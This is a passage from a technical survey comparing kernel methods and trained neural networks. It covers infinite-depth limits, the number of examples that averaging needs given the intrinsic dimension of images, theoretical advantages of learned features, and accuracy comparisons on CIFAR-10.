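The same process turns the kernel machine into a smoother, which predicts by averaging training labels. In a very deep network of this type, the similarities between different training examples are negligible compared with each example's similarity to itself. The kernel machine's equations then separate, and each example's coefficient becomes proportional to its own label. With labels of 1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i y_i K(x_i,x)$, a vote in which each training example is weighted by its similarity to $x$.

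When $A=A'=0$, similarities collapse so fast that the nearest training example outweighs all the others combined, and the network copies its label. When $A\neq0$, similarities do not collapse. For ReLU, the rescaled kernel tends to 1 for identical inputs and to 1/4 for every pair of different inputs, however alike they are. Every training example then has the same influence on every new input, so the network takes a majority vote. If the training set contains 501 dogs and 499 cats, it labels every new photograph a dog. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this for most functions with $A\neq0$, but a borderline class with $B'=1$, which includes ReLU, is only partly understood. All the members of that class that anyone had analysed gave majority vote.

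Networks in the singular-kernel case have a singularity of order

$$\text{order}=-2\,\frac{\log (A'^2)}{\log B'} ,$$

and they are consistent when this order equals the dimension $d$ of the data. The condition is the one that Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak had found for the Hilbert estimate, and the proof relies on their theorem. For the cubic function in the table, $A'^2=1/2$ and $B'=2$, so the order is 2 and the network is consistent for two-dimensional data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a suitable polynomial for every other dimension. Each is built so that $B'=2$ and $A'^2=2^{-d/2}$ when $d$ is at least 2, which makes the order equal to $d$.

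So the answer to Mitra's question is yes for classification. Some networks trained by gradient descent, in the limit of infinite width and depth, interpolate their data and reach the Bayes error in any dimension. This does not contradict the result of Li and colleagues, which concerns the numerical output of networks whose kernel stays finite.

The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because the activation function has to match the dimension of the data and the theorem assumes data that spread over a $d$-dimensional part of a sphere. Natural images probably occupy a set of much lower, unknown dimension, so the number of pixels would not determine the right function. A mismatch matters, because a network with a singularity of order 2 behaves much like a majority vote on ten-dimensional data. ReLU networks, which people use in practice, do even worse and become useless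 in this limit. Very deep fully connected ReLU networks also perform badly in experiments, so the limit does capture a real effect of depth, but it cannot explain why practical ReLU networks succeed.

These networks still fail at regression. The similarity between a new input and every training example shrinks towards zero with depth, so the output shrinks too. Classification still works because it needs only the output's sign, which is preserved, but regression needs its size, and the network predicts a value near zero almost everywhere. Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, found the same difference between classification and regression in networks of finite depth. They studied units that output only 1 or −1, as simplified models of nerve cells that either fire or stay silent. They approximated these units with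 increasingly steep smooth functions, because the units themselves have no useful derivative. As the steepness grew, the NTK became infinite for identical inputs but stayed finite for different ones. The resulting classifier is again a vote weighted by a singular kernel, and the regression again returns the training labels at the training examples and zero elsewhere. A network can therefore become this type of average without infinite depth, although consistency would still require a singularity of the right order.

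These proofs leave open a question from 2021 about finite networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say it is unknown whether networks of finite width and depth can both interpolate and be consistent, and whether they would need fewer examples than infinite ones. Infinite networks need a great many, because the error of singular-kernel classifiers of the Hilbert type falls only logarithmically with the number of examples. wiNN avoids this slow rate by limiting the vote to $k$ neighbours, but the infinitely deep network has no equivalent of $k$.

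The networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues are in the kernel regime, so they learn no features. Their inputs lie on a sphere, where the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the networks compare photographs by raw pixel distance, as wiNN does. The consistency of these networks is a second proof that a method can reach the Bayes error without learning features. The theorem does not cover networks whose kernel changes during training.

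## Calculations of how much data averaging and feature learning need

### From a rate to a number of examples

Consistency promises a low error eventually, and a rate of convergence turns "eventually" into a number of examples. With the best choice of $k$, the squared error of wiNN falls as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, as derived above. Setting this equal to a target error $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives

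$$n(\epsilon)\approx\left(\frac1\epsilon\right)^{1+\frac{d}{2\alpha}} .$$

Mitra's estimate of a million examples comes from putting an effective dimension of 10, smoothness $\alpha=1$ and a squared error of 0.1 into this formula, which gives $10^{1+5}$.

Counting neighbours gives the same number. If the label noise has variance 1, averaging 10 labels reduces it to 0.1. If the target's slope is at most 1, neighbours within a distance of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, keep the squared bias below 0.1. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.32 takes up about $0.32^{10}$, or one hundred-thousandth, of a region of size 1. For 10 examples to fall inside it, the data set has to contain about a million. Like the formula, this count leaves out constant factors.

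The formula gives a million examples for a squared error of 0.1 in estimating $\eta$, the probability that the label is 1, although Mitra describes this as the number needed for "90% accuracy". A squared error of 0.1 is a modest goal, since a rule that always answers one half has a squared error of at most 0.25. Mitra's paper gives a separate bound for classification, in which the excess error is at most the square root of the squared error. Guaranteeing an excess classification error of 0.1 with this bound requires a squared error of 0.01, for which the formula gives $100^{6}$, or $10^{12}$, examples, far more labelled images than any data set contains.

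The trillion is pessimistic because the bound allows for a great many inputs on which the two classes are almost equally likely. Xing and colleagues' rate for classification takes account of such inputs through the exponent $\beta$, which is larger the rarer they are. Inverting it gives

$$n(\epsilon)\approx\left(\frac1\epsilon\right)^{\frac{2\alpha+d}{\alpha(\beta+1)}} .$$

With $\beta=0$, which assumes nothing about how rare ambiguous inputs are, Mitra's example needs $10^{12}$ data points. With $\beta=1$ it needs $10^6$, so the original figure holds for classification if ambiguous inputs are moderately rare. With $\beta=3$ it needs $10^3$. The number needed therefore depends as much on how cleanly the classes separate as on the dimension.

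The number of examples also depends on the target's slope. If the slope is $\lambda$ instead of 1, neighbours have to be $\lambda$ times closer to keep the bias down, and the number of examples grows by a factor of $\lambda^d$. Doubling the slope in ten dimensions multiplies the requirement by 1,024, from a million examples to about a billion. This quantifies Bengio and colleagues' point about wrinkles. Smoother targets need fewer examples, and with $\alpha=2$ the requirement in the example falls to about 3,200.

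### How many dimensions images have

Mitra assumed an effective dimension of 10 without measuring it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it for seven standard image data sets. Their method relies on how distances grow from one neighbour to the next. On a surface of dimension $d$, the number of examples within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the tenth neighbour is about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the fifth. That is 41% farther in two dimensions and less than 3% farther in 25. With $r_j$ again the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th neighbour, the estimate $\hat d$ at $x$ satisfies

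$$\frac{1}{\hat d(x)}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j},$$

and the estimate for the whole data set combines these values. As a check, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with an image generator that has 128 input numbers and held all but 10 of them at zero. The estimates settled at around 10.

The table applies the first formula above to their estimates, with $\alpha=1$ and a squared error of 0.1. The ranges come from varying the number of neighbours from 3 to 20.

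| Data set | Pixel values per image | Estimated dimension | Training images | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 60,000 | $3\times10^4$ to $3\times10^7$ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 | 73,000 | $3\times10^5$ to $3\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 50,000 | $3\times10^7$ to $10^{14}$ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 1.3 million | $10^{14}$ to $3\times10^{22}$ |

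All these dimensions are much smaller than the number of pixel values, but only the digits and house numbers have an estimate as low as Mitra's 10. CIFAR-10 would need at least 600 times as many examples as it has, and ImageNet nearly 100 million times as many. Smaller tasks have lower estimates. For pairs of ImageNet classes at 32 by 32 pixels, Pope and colleagues found a dimension between 15 and 22, which still implies at least 300 million examples.

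Newer work suggests that the estimates are too low. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested ten estimators on shapes of known dimension. An estimator of the same type as Pope and colleagues' returned 8.7 for a 10-dimensional shape, 17.2 for a 24-dimensional one and 35.7 for a 70-dimensional one. In high dimensions even the nearest examples are far away, and the number of examples within a given distance no longer follows the local formula. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the sample needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. It therefore treats estimates from the two nearest neighbours as lower bounds, though it considers the available samples sufficient for everyday image categories. Noise in the data,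 by contrast, biases estimates upward.

Diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, give much larger estimates of dimension. The technique comes from *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022). When a little noise is added to an image, the model's correction points almost straight back to the surface on which real images lie. Many such corrections around one image span all the directions that lead off the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the surface's dimension. On spheres of dimension 10 and 50 inside a 100-dimensional space, the technique gave 11 and 51. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates for MNIST of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the neighbour-based figures as severe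 underestimates.

Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension disagree even on the simplest digit. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports eight estimates for 6,742 images of the digit 1. Seven are between 8 and 15, and the eighth is 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways (two for the camera's position and one for the lighting), the estimator that gave 85 gave 26, while the other seven gave between 3.5 and 10. This is evidence against the estimate of 85, but the diffusion-based estimate of 66 comes from a different method that did well on shapes of known dimension.

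Each extra dimension multiplies the number of examples by about three. A dimension of 8 for the digit 1 implies 100,000 examples and a dimension of 66 implies $10^{34}$, so uncertainty in the measured dimension makes the result very uncertain. However, even the lowest estimates for ImageNet are far from the value that Mitra's argument requires.

### A limit for every method

Averaging already has the best rate that any method can guarantee from smoothness alone, so a cleverer method would not escape these requirements. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, wrote the limit out explicitly. Suppose that inputs spread evenly over a set of dimension $d$ and diameter 1, that labels carry Gaussian noise of variance 1, and that the target $f$ has a slope of at most $\lambda$. Then for every method and every $n$, some target in this class satisfies

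$$\mathbb E\,(f_n(x)-f(x))^2\;\ge\;C\,\lambda^{\frac{2d}{2+d}}\;n^{-\frac{2}{2+d}},$$

where $f_n$ is what the method predicts after $n$ examples and $C$ doesn't depend on $n$ or $\lambda$.

The standard construction behind the bound divides the set into cells of width $r$ and gives each cell a bump of height about $\lambda r$, so that the target has a slope of about $\lambda$. Independent coin tosses decide whether each bump points up or down, so a method has to determine each direction from the roughly $nr^d$ examples in that cell. The examples are too noisy to do this reliably if $\lambda^2r^2$ is below $1/(nr^d)$. At the cell width where the two are equal, a method can do little better than guess, and its squared error is about $\lambda^2r^2$, which works out to the expression above. In Mitra's example, this width is 0.32, which gives about 100,000 cells with 10 examples in each.

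The bound also applies to neural networks, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images classify more than 95% of new ones correctly. Photographs and their labels must therefore be easier to learn than the worst smooth target. They might be easier in a way that also helps averaging. If classes overlap very little, so that $\beta=5$, the classification formula gives about 46,000 examples for a dimension of 26, close to the size of CIFAR-10. Or the target might have a structure that networks can use and averaging can't. Measured error curves give evidence about this, because with smoothness alone and $d=26$, halving the squared error would take about 16,000 ($2^{14}$) times as many examples.

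Kpotufe's bound holds for any distance measure, and no method can beat it for a given distance. A learned representation can help by changing the distance, because the same target may have a gentler slope under the new distance, or the data may have fewer dimensions. A distance that ignores irrelevant variation has both effects.

### Nearest neighbours adapt to low dimension

Kpotufe's main result shows that nearest neighbours benefit when data lie on a thin, curved sheet, without having to find the sheet. This undercuts a popular argument for representation learning, which is that images occupy such a sheet in the space of all pixel patterns and that networks succeed because they find it.

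Kpotufe defines dimension locally, by how quickly examples thin out as one zooms in on an input. If $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$, the data have dimension $d$ near $x$ if, for every smaller ball,

$$\mu(B(x,r))\le C\,s^{-d}\,\mu(B(x,sr)),\qquad 0<s<1 .$$

Halving the radius then leaves at least $1/(C2^d)$ of the examples. With high probability, the squared error of a $k$-nearest-neighbour average at $x$ is at most of order

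$$\frac{\text{noise}\times\log n}{k}\;+\;\lambda^2r^2\left(\frac{k}{n\,\mu(B(x,r))}\right)^{2/d}.$$

The $d$ in the exponent is the local dimension, and the number of pixels affects only the constants. This is because the average uses the closest examples, and the distance to the $k$-th neighbour shrinks at a rate set by the sheet's dimension.

The best $k$ depends on $d$, but Kpotufe gives a way to choose it without estimating $d$. For each new input, the method increases $k$ until the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbour reaches a guess at the variance, which is proportional to $1/k$. This gives a $k$ near the best one, and the resulting error is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound for the local dimension.

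For example, photographs of an object on a turntable lie on a closed curve, however many pixels they have, because only the angle varies. With $d=1$ and a slope of 1, averaging needs about 30 examples to reach a squared error of 0.1. Even if the curve winds so tightly that it seems to fill pixel space from a distance, averaging reaches the one-dimensional rate once the examples are dense enough for the nearest neighbours to lie on the same stretch of the curve.

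*Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) extends the result to other degrees of smoothness $\alpha$ for data on a smooth surface. The exponent again doesn't depend on the pixel count, but the theorem requires $k$ to be at least $256$ times the pixel count times two logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 images, that means averaging over more than 786,000 neighbours. The guarantee therefore applies in the limit of large data and gives no numerical bound for datasets of practical size.

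Kpotufe's theorem also doesn't quite cover wiNN, because the bound contains the ratio of the largest possible weight to the smallest, and wiNN's weights have no largest value. The variance calculation for wiNN does carry over, but $d$ in the condition $\delta<d/2$ is then the intrinsic dimension. For images with 3,072 pixel values, $\delta=20$ is far below the limit of 1,536 given by the pixel count, but above the limit of 13 that applies if the images have 26 intrinsic dimensions. Mitra mentions logarithmic weights, $\log(r_{k+1}/r_i)$, which grow slowly enough to avoid this problem in any dimension.

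Networks also adapt to data of low intrinsic dimension. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) treats this as an established result, and *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) derives error bounds for trained nonlinear models that depend on the data's intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell basenjis from beagles in generated pictures whose intrinsic dimension they set to 16, 32, 64 or 128. The network needed more examples at higher intrinsic dimensions, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels on a side while holding the intrinsic dimension at 128 made little or no difference. Low-dimensional data therefore help both averaging and networks, and don't by themselves make learned features necessary.

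### Targets with more structure than smoothness

Learned features can reduce the number of examples needed when the label depends on the input through a simple structure that distances between inputs don't capture. For example, suppose a target combines eight inputs in pairs, combines the four results in pairs, and then merges the last two into one output. If each of the seven steps has a bounded slope, the whole function does too, and averaging over eight-dimensional neighbourhoods needs about $10^{5}$ examples to reach a squared error of 0.1.

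Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that networks of ReLU units can do much better on such compositions. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of a suitable network falls at a rate set by the hardest single step. Each step here has two inputs, so the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and 100 examples are enough instead of 100,000, again ignoring constants. With 64 inputs combined in the same way, averaging would need $10^{33}$ examples, while the network's exponent would not change. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that wavelet series, a classical method with fixed features, converge more slowly than networks on some compositions. The theorem applies to the network that fits the data best among those with mostly zero weights, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds such a network.

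Another structure that can reduce the data needed is a hidden direction. A **single-index** target has the form $f(x)=g(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, where $\theta$ is an unknown direction in the $d$-dimensional input space and $g$ is a function of one number. For example, a patient's risk might depend on one weighted sum of a hundred blood measurements. A **multi-index** target depends on a few such sums. Someone who knew $\theta$ could project every input onto it and average in one dimension, with about 30 examples. Without $\theta$, averaging by ordinary distance requires patients who resemble each other in all hundred measurements.

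### A cubic function of one direction among a hundred

Single-index targets, which depend on the input only through its component $z$ along one direction $\theta$, allow a precise comparison between kernel machines and networks. Suppose the inputs have $d=100$ coordinates and are spread evenly in all directions, $\theta$ is unknown, and the target is $g(z)=z^3-3z$, a pure cubic that is uncorrelated with any linear or quadratic function of the input.

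A rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The Gaussian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network are both examples. After training on $n$ examples, a kernel machine with such a kernel predicts with a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(x_1,\cdot),\dots,K(x_n,\cdot)$. Training chooses the weights, but the functions do not depend on $\theta$, so the machine can approximate the target only as well as some weighted sum of these functions can.

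Pure cubic functions of 100 coordinates form a space of many dimensions. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, give the formula for degree $p$:

$$D_{p,d}=\frac{2p+d-2}{p}\binom{p+d-3}{p-1},\qquad D_{3,100}=\frac{104}{3}\times4950=171{,}600 .$$

As $\theta$ ranges over all directions, the targets are spread equally over all 171,600 dimensions of this space. Any $n$ functions span at most $n$ dimensions, so on average over $\theta$ they can express at most a share $n/171{,}600$ of the target's squared size. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same expected performance for every $\theta$, so this limit on its expected performance holds for each target. With 10,000 examples the kernel machine therefore captures less than 6% of the target, and it needs at least 154,000 to capture 90%, even with noiseless labels. For large $d$ the number of dimensions is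 about $d^p/p!$, which is why people say that kernels need on the order of $d^p$ examples. That rule of thumb omits the factor of $3!$, so it gives a million here.

No method can succeed with far fewer than $d$ examples, because specifying the direction takes $d-1$ numbers. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network trained with a procedure based on gradient descent comes close to this limit. For any polynomial $g$, the network needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ times a power of $\log d$. If the power were 2, this would be about 2,100 examples for $d=100$, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the degree of $g$. The requirement grows almost linearly with $d$ for every degree, whereas the kernel's requirement grows as $d^3$ for a cubic.

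In earlier proofs, the number of examples a network needed was $d$ raised to a power that grows with $p$, much as for kernels. In those proofs $p$ was the **information exponent**, the lowest degree that appears when $g$ is written as a sum of uncorrelated polynomials. It equals 3 for $z^3-3z$ but 1 for $z^3$, because $z^3$ correlates with $z$. The difficulty was at the start of training, when a unit's direction is random. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with $\theta$. The part of the gradient that pulls a unit towards $\theta$ is proportional to the overlap raised to the power $p-1$, which is 0.01 when $p=3$, so it takes many examples for this pull to stand out from the noise.

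Lee and colleagues got around the weak start by using the same batch of examples more than once. The second gradient depends nonlinearly on the labels, because the first update has already changed the network in response to them. This helps because a nonlinear function of the labels, such as their square, can be easier to learn from. The square of $z^3-3z$ contains a quadratic part, $18(z^2-1)$, so squared labels correlate with a quadratic function of the hidden direction, which takes far fewer examples to detect than a cubic one. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends results of this kind to targets with several hidden directions.

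Lee and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, and they analyse a particular procedure rather than those commonly used for training. The kernel's disadvantage also depends on how many directions the data vary in. If the inputs varied evenly in only 10 dimensions, pure cubics would form a space of $D_{3,10}=210$ dimensions, and a few hundred examples could be enough for the kernel machine. The advantage of learned features on such targets is therefore smaller when the data have low intrinsic dimension, and large when the data vary in many directions and the label depends on few.

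### Parities and staircases

Let each input be a string of 100 bits, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A sparse **parity** is the product of a few of these bits, say three, whose positions are unknown. The 161,700 ways to choose three positions give functions that are uncorrelated with each other, so the counting argument for cubics applies again, and $n$ fixed features capture on average at most a share $n/161{,}700$ of the right function. Nearest neighbours also do badly. The closest of a million random strings typically differs from a new one in about 26 positions, and the two labels then agree only about 55% of the time. But trying every combination almost always identifies the three positions from 25 noiseless examples.

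A **staircase** function builds up to such a product one step at a time, as in $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. Gradient descent can learn $x_1$ first, because $x_1$ correlates with the label by itself. Once a unit responds to $x_1$, the network can learn $x_1x_2$ as a small change to that existing feature, and then $x_1x_2x_3$. The lower steps don't help a fixed kernel in this way, because learning $x_1$ doesn't change its similarity measure.

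*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) lists proofs that networks have a computational advantage over fixed features on sparse parities and staircases. But for parities that may involve any number of the $d$ bits, researchers strongly believe that ordinary gradient training needs exponential time, which is about as bad as fixed features. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, learns those parities quickly.

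### A gap that holds for any distribution of inputs

All these advantages rely on a specific distribution of inputs, such as Gaussian coordinates or random bits. A sceptic could object that real data look nothing like this, and that for every realistic distribution some fixed feature map might do as well. In 2026, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues formally asked whether a natural network that learns a class of targets by gradient training under every input distribution must have a training time at least as large as the size of the best fixed feature map. Barzilai proved that such a network can take less time.

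The targets in Barzilai's proof are rules on $m^3$ input bits, split into $m$ blocks of $m^2$. Each block has its own condition, which lists bits that must be on and bits that must be off, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. Earlier work had shown that any fixed list of features whose weighted sums can represent all such rules must contain at least $2^{cm}$ features, for some constant $c>0$.

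The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each unit sees a single block. Training takes one step on the hidden layer, with random noise added to the units' thresholds, and then trains only the output weights. The noise makes some hidden units respond to just a handful of positive examples. After the step, such a unit counts the bit settings in a new input that none of those examples had. When the new input meets the block's condition the count tends to be low, and the output layer combines many counts into an approximate test of the condition. The total training time is at most

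$$\exp\!\bigl(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\epsilon))\bigr)$$

for an error of $\epsilon$, under every distribution of inputs. For large $m$ this grows more slowly than $2^{cm}$.

This is the most general proof of an advantage for learned features, but it guarantees the advantage only at enormous sizes. With every constant set to 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound on the network's training time drops below $2^m$ only when $m$ reaches several hundred million, though the true training time may be much shorter than the bound. The network's units are also wired to the same blocks as the target, so part of the structure comes from the architecture. The result concerns computing time and the length of the feature list, not the number of examples, which can be small even when the feature list has to be long.

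### Where fixed kernels win

Theory from 2026 also describes cases in which fixed features do better. Gu and colleagues compared two small models that use attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine the parts of their input. Each task has its own hidden direction, and each prompt contains worked examples of one task, followed by a new input to label. The kernel learner expands the inputs into a fixed list of 559 linear and quadratic features and then applies attention. The feature learner applies attention to the 32 raw coordinates and learns a nonlinear function of the result.

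The number of worked examples needed in the prompt follows the same pattern as in the cubic calculation. Gu and colleagues proved that the kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to recover the degree-$k$ part of the target, while the feature learner recovers every part with on the order of $d$. But the kernel learner did better on the tasks used in training. These came from a pool of only 24, and after 1.2 million training prompts the kernel learner's error on them was 0.037, against 0.046 for the feature learner. The kernel learner has about 312,000 adjustable numbers in its attention matrix and the feature learner has 1,024, so the kernel learner has more room to store individual tasks. On new tasks the kernel learner's error was 0.657, against 0.354 for the feature learner.

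On new tasks, the kernel learner did better than the feature learner only with few training prompts, around the point where the feature learner has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly and its error peaks. The kernel learner also handles changes in prompt length better. A longer prompt at test time always improves its performance, whereas the feature learner tunes its nonlinear function to the length of its training prompts and can get worse when the length changes.

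*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* gives a case in which learned features cannot help. A deep linear network takes a single gradient step on a target that is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin compared the features before and after that step by fitting a penalised kernel machine to each. The step only multiplies the kernel machine's predictions by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the kernel machine with the original features and the best penalty is never worse than any version with the learned ones. This fits the counting argument, since a linear target has degree 1 and fixed features need only about $d$ examples to learn it.

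Learned features can outperform the original ones in the same model if the inputs vary more strongly in one direction and the target depends on that direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin give a formula for the conditions. With one example for every five input coordinates and a variance 21 times larger along that direction than along the others, they prove that learned features do better when the ratio of the signal in that direction to the label noise is between about 0.09 and 0.58. If the target doesn't depend on that direction, the original features with the best penalty again do at least as well, however strongly the inputs vary along it.

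## Contests between fixed-kernel methods and trained networks

The calculations above compare methods on targets that mathematicians designed. For natural photographs, nobody knows how smooth the target is or what hidden structure it has, so the benefit of learned features can only be measured by experiment. The usual experiment trains a network and a kernel machine with a fixed similarity measure on the same images, then compares their accuracy on new ones. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and horses.

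### Similarity built from an architecture

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) put the error of a generic kernel on CIFAR-10's raw pixels at about 40% and that of a kernel derived from a convolutional network at about 10% (*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*). Neither kernel depends on the labels.

Generic kernels do badly because they ignore the layout of an image. The Gaussian kernel, for example, depends only on the sum of squared differences between the pixel values of two images. Scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would leave these sums and all the predictions unchanged, although a person could no longer tell a frog from a ship.

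A convolutional kernel compares two images in three steps:

1. It compares every small patch of one image with every small patch of the other. Each image has 1,024 positions, so this takes about a million comparisons.
2. For each pair of positions, it averages the similarities of the surrounding pairs and applies a fixed formula to the result. It repeats this once per layer, so the comparison gradually takes in larger regions.
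3. It averages the final similarities over all pairs of positions, an operation called pooling. A frog on the left of one photograph can then match a frog on the right of another.

Adlam and colleagues estimate that comparing all the images in CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor takes under a minute with a Gaussian kernel and around 300 hours with the convolutional kernel.

The drop in error from 40% to 10% therefore comes from built-in similarity, not from raw distance or from training. But built-in similarity depends partly on labelled data, because researchers keep the architectures that do well on such data. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, point out that the designers of one convolutional kernel, which reached 89.8% accuracy, tuned it on the CIFAR-10 test images.

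### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* gave the first efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network with pooling. Its comparison with trained networks deliberately left out the extra techniques that usually raise a network's accuracy. The best kernel, from an 11-layer architecture, reached 77.4% accuracy, about ten points above the previous best for a fixed kernel. The trained network with the same architecture reached 82.9%.

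Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate at three layers (64.5% to 60.0%), but the network was more accurate at 21 (75.6% to 64.1%). The network's accuracy rose with depth, while the kernel's stayed between 64% and 66%. Pooling made a larger difference than training did. At 11 layers, it added 11.5 points to the kernel's accuracy and 13.4 to the network's, while the network with pooling beat the kernel with pooling by 5.5 points.

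Lee and colleagues ran a broader comparison with three architectures. They trained each network plainly at a small learning rate, then again with techniques that usually help, such as augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The kernel columns show the better of the NTK and a simpler related kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer is trained.

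| Architecture | Kernel, plain | Network, plain | Kernel, augmented | Network, augmented and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6 | 47.8 | 62.4 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.8 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 85.6 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 78.0 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

In the plain comparison, the kernel is 11 points more accurate than the fully connected network and almost 3 points less accurate than the convolutional network with pooling. The fully connected kernel's lead comes mainly from averaging away the variation caused by a network's random starting weights, and has little to do with its similarity measure. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 separately trained networks, the fully connected accuracy rose to 58.1%, nearly level with the kernel.

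With augmentation and tuning, the networks beat the kernels in every row. The tuning includes larger learning rates and weight decay, which penalises large weights, and both can move a network out of the kernel regime. The convolutional network without pooling gains the most, about 25 points. In an infinitely wide network without pooling, using the same filters at every position has no effect on the predictions. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting the test images. A wide network of this type lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower one trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. In this architecture, then, sharing filters across positions helps only if training also changes the features.

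The comparison with data augmentation somewhat favours the networks. A network can train on a newly altered copy of each image on every pass through the data, but a kernel machine needs the similarity of every pair of images, so ten times as many images take a hundred times as much computation. Lee and colleagues worked around this by training up to 50 kernel machines, each on differently altered images, and averaging their predictions.

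Adlam and colleagues removed much of this handicap by spreading the work over many processors. They trained single kernel machines on up to five million images, for which the similarities between images alone fill about 100 terabytes. Using 20 altered versions of CIFAR-10, a million images in all, the fully connected kernel reached 64.1% accuracy, the convolutional kernel without pooling 81.3%, and the best kernel with pooling 91.2%. More augmentation thus closed much of the gap for the architecture without pooling, for which the trained network reaches 85.6%.

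The 91.2% figure was the highest anyone had published for a fixed kernel, and Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, still cite it as the benchmark for traditional infinite-width networks. Their own kernel method reaches 94.5%, and its predecessor in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reached 92.7%, but both learn their kernels from the labels.

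A trained network with the same type of architecture as the 91.2% kernel reaches 96.0%, so the kernel makes a little over twice as many errors. The kernel also makes about twice as many errors on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs (20.6% against 10.2%). Networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of other photographs exceed 99% on CIFAR-10. A fixed kernel can't benefit from pretraining, because it has no learned features to carry over from one data set to the next.

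Adlam and colleagues also tested how far extra data can make up for a poor similarity measure, using CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. After training on two million of these images, the fully connected kernel classified 69.9% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In Lee and colleagues' plain comparison, the convolutional kernel with pooling had reached 78.0% with fewer than 50,000 training images. With 1.6 million synthetic training images, a convolutional kernel with pooling reached 89.5% on new synthetic images, about the same as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which reached 89.4%.

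The kernel was also competitive on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. It reached 44.7% accuracy, between ResNet-18 at 43.1% and a newer design, ConvMixer-16, at 45.4%. But neither network used augmentation, and networks that do exceed 60%. Adlam and colleagues did not test the kernel on the full ImageNet. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as one from CIFAR-10, and comparing two images takes 49 × 49, or 2,401, times as much computation.

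### How fast the error falls

An accuracy at one data-set size can mislead, because the order of two methods may change as data accumulate. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared whole learning curves. For many methods, the test error falls roughly as a power of the number $n$ of training examples,

$$\text{error}(n)\approx a\,n^{-\beta},$$

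where $\beta$ is the scaling exponent. Suppose two methods both have an error of 20% at 1,000 examples, and their exponents are 0.2 and 0.3. At a million examples their errors are 5.0% and 2.5%. A contest at 1,000 examples would have ended in a tie and missed the difference. Exponents also tend to depend less than single accuracies do on choices such as the learning rate.

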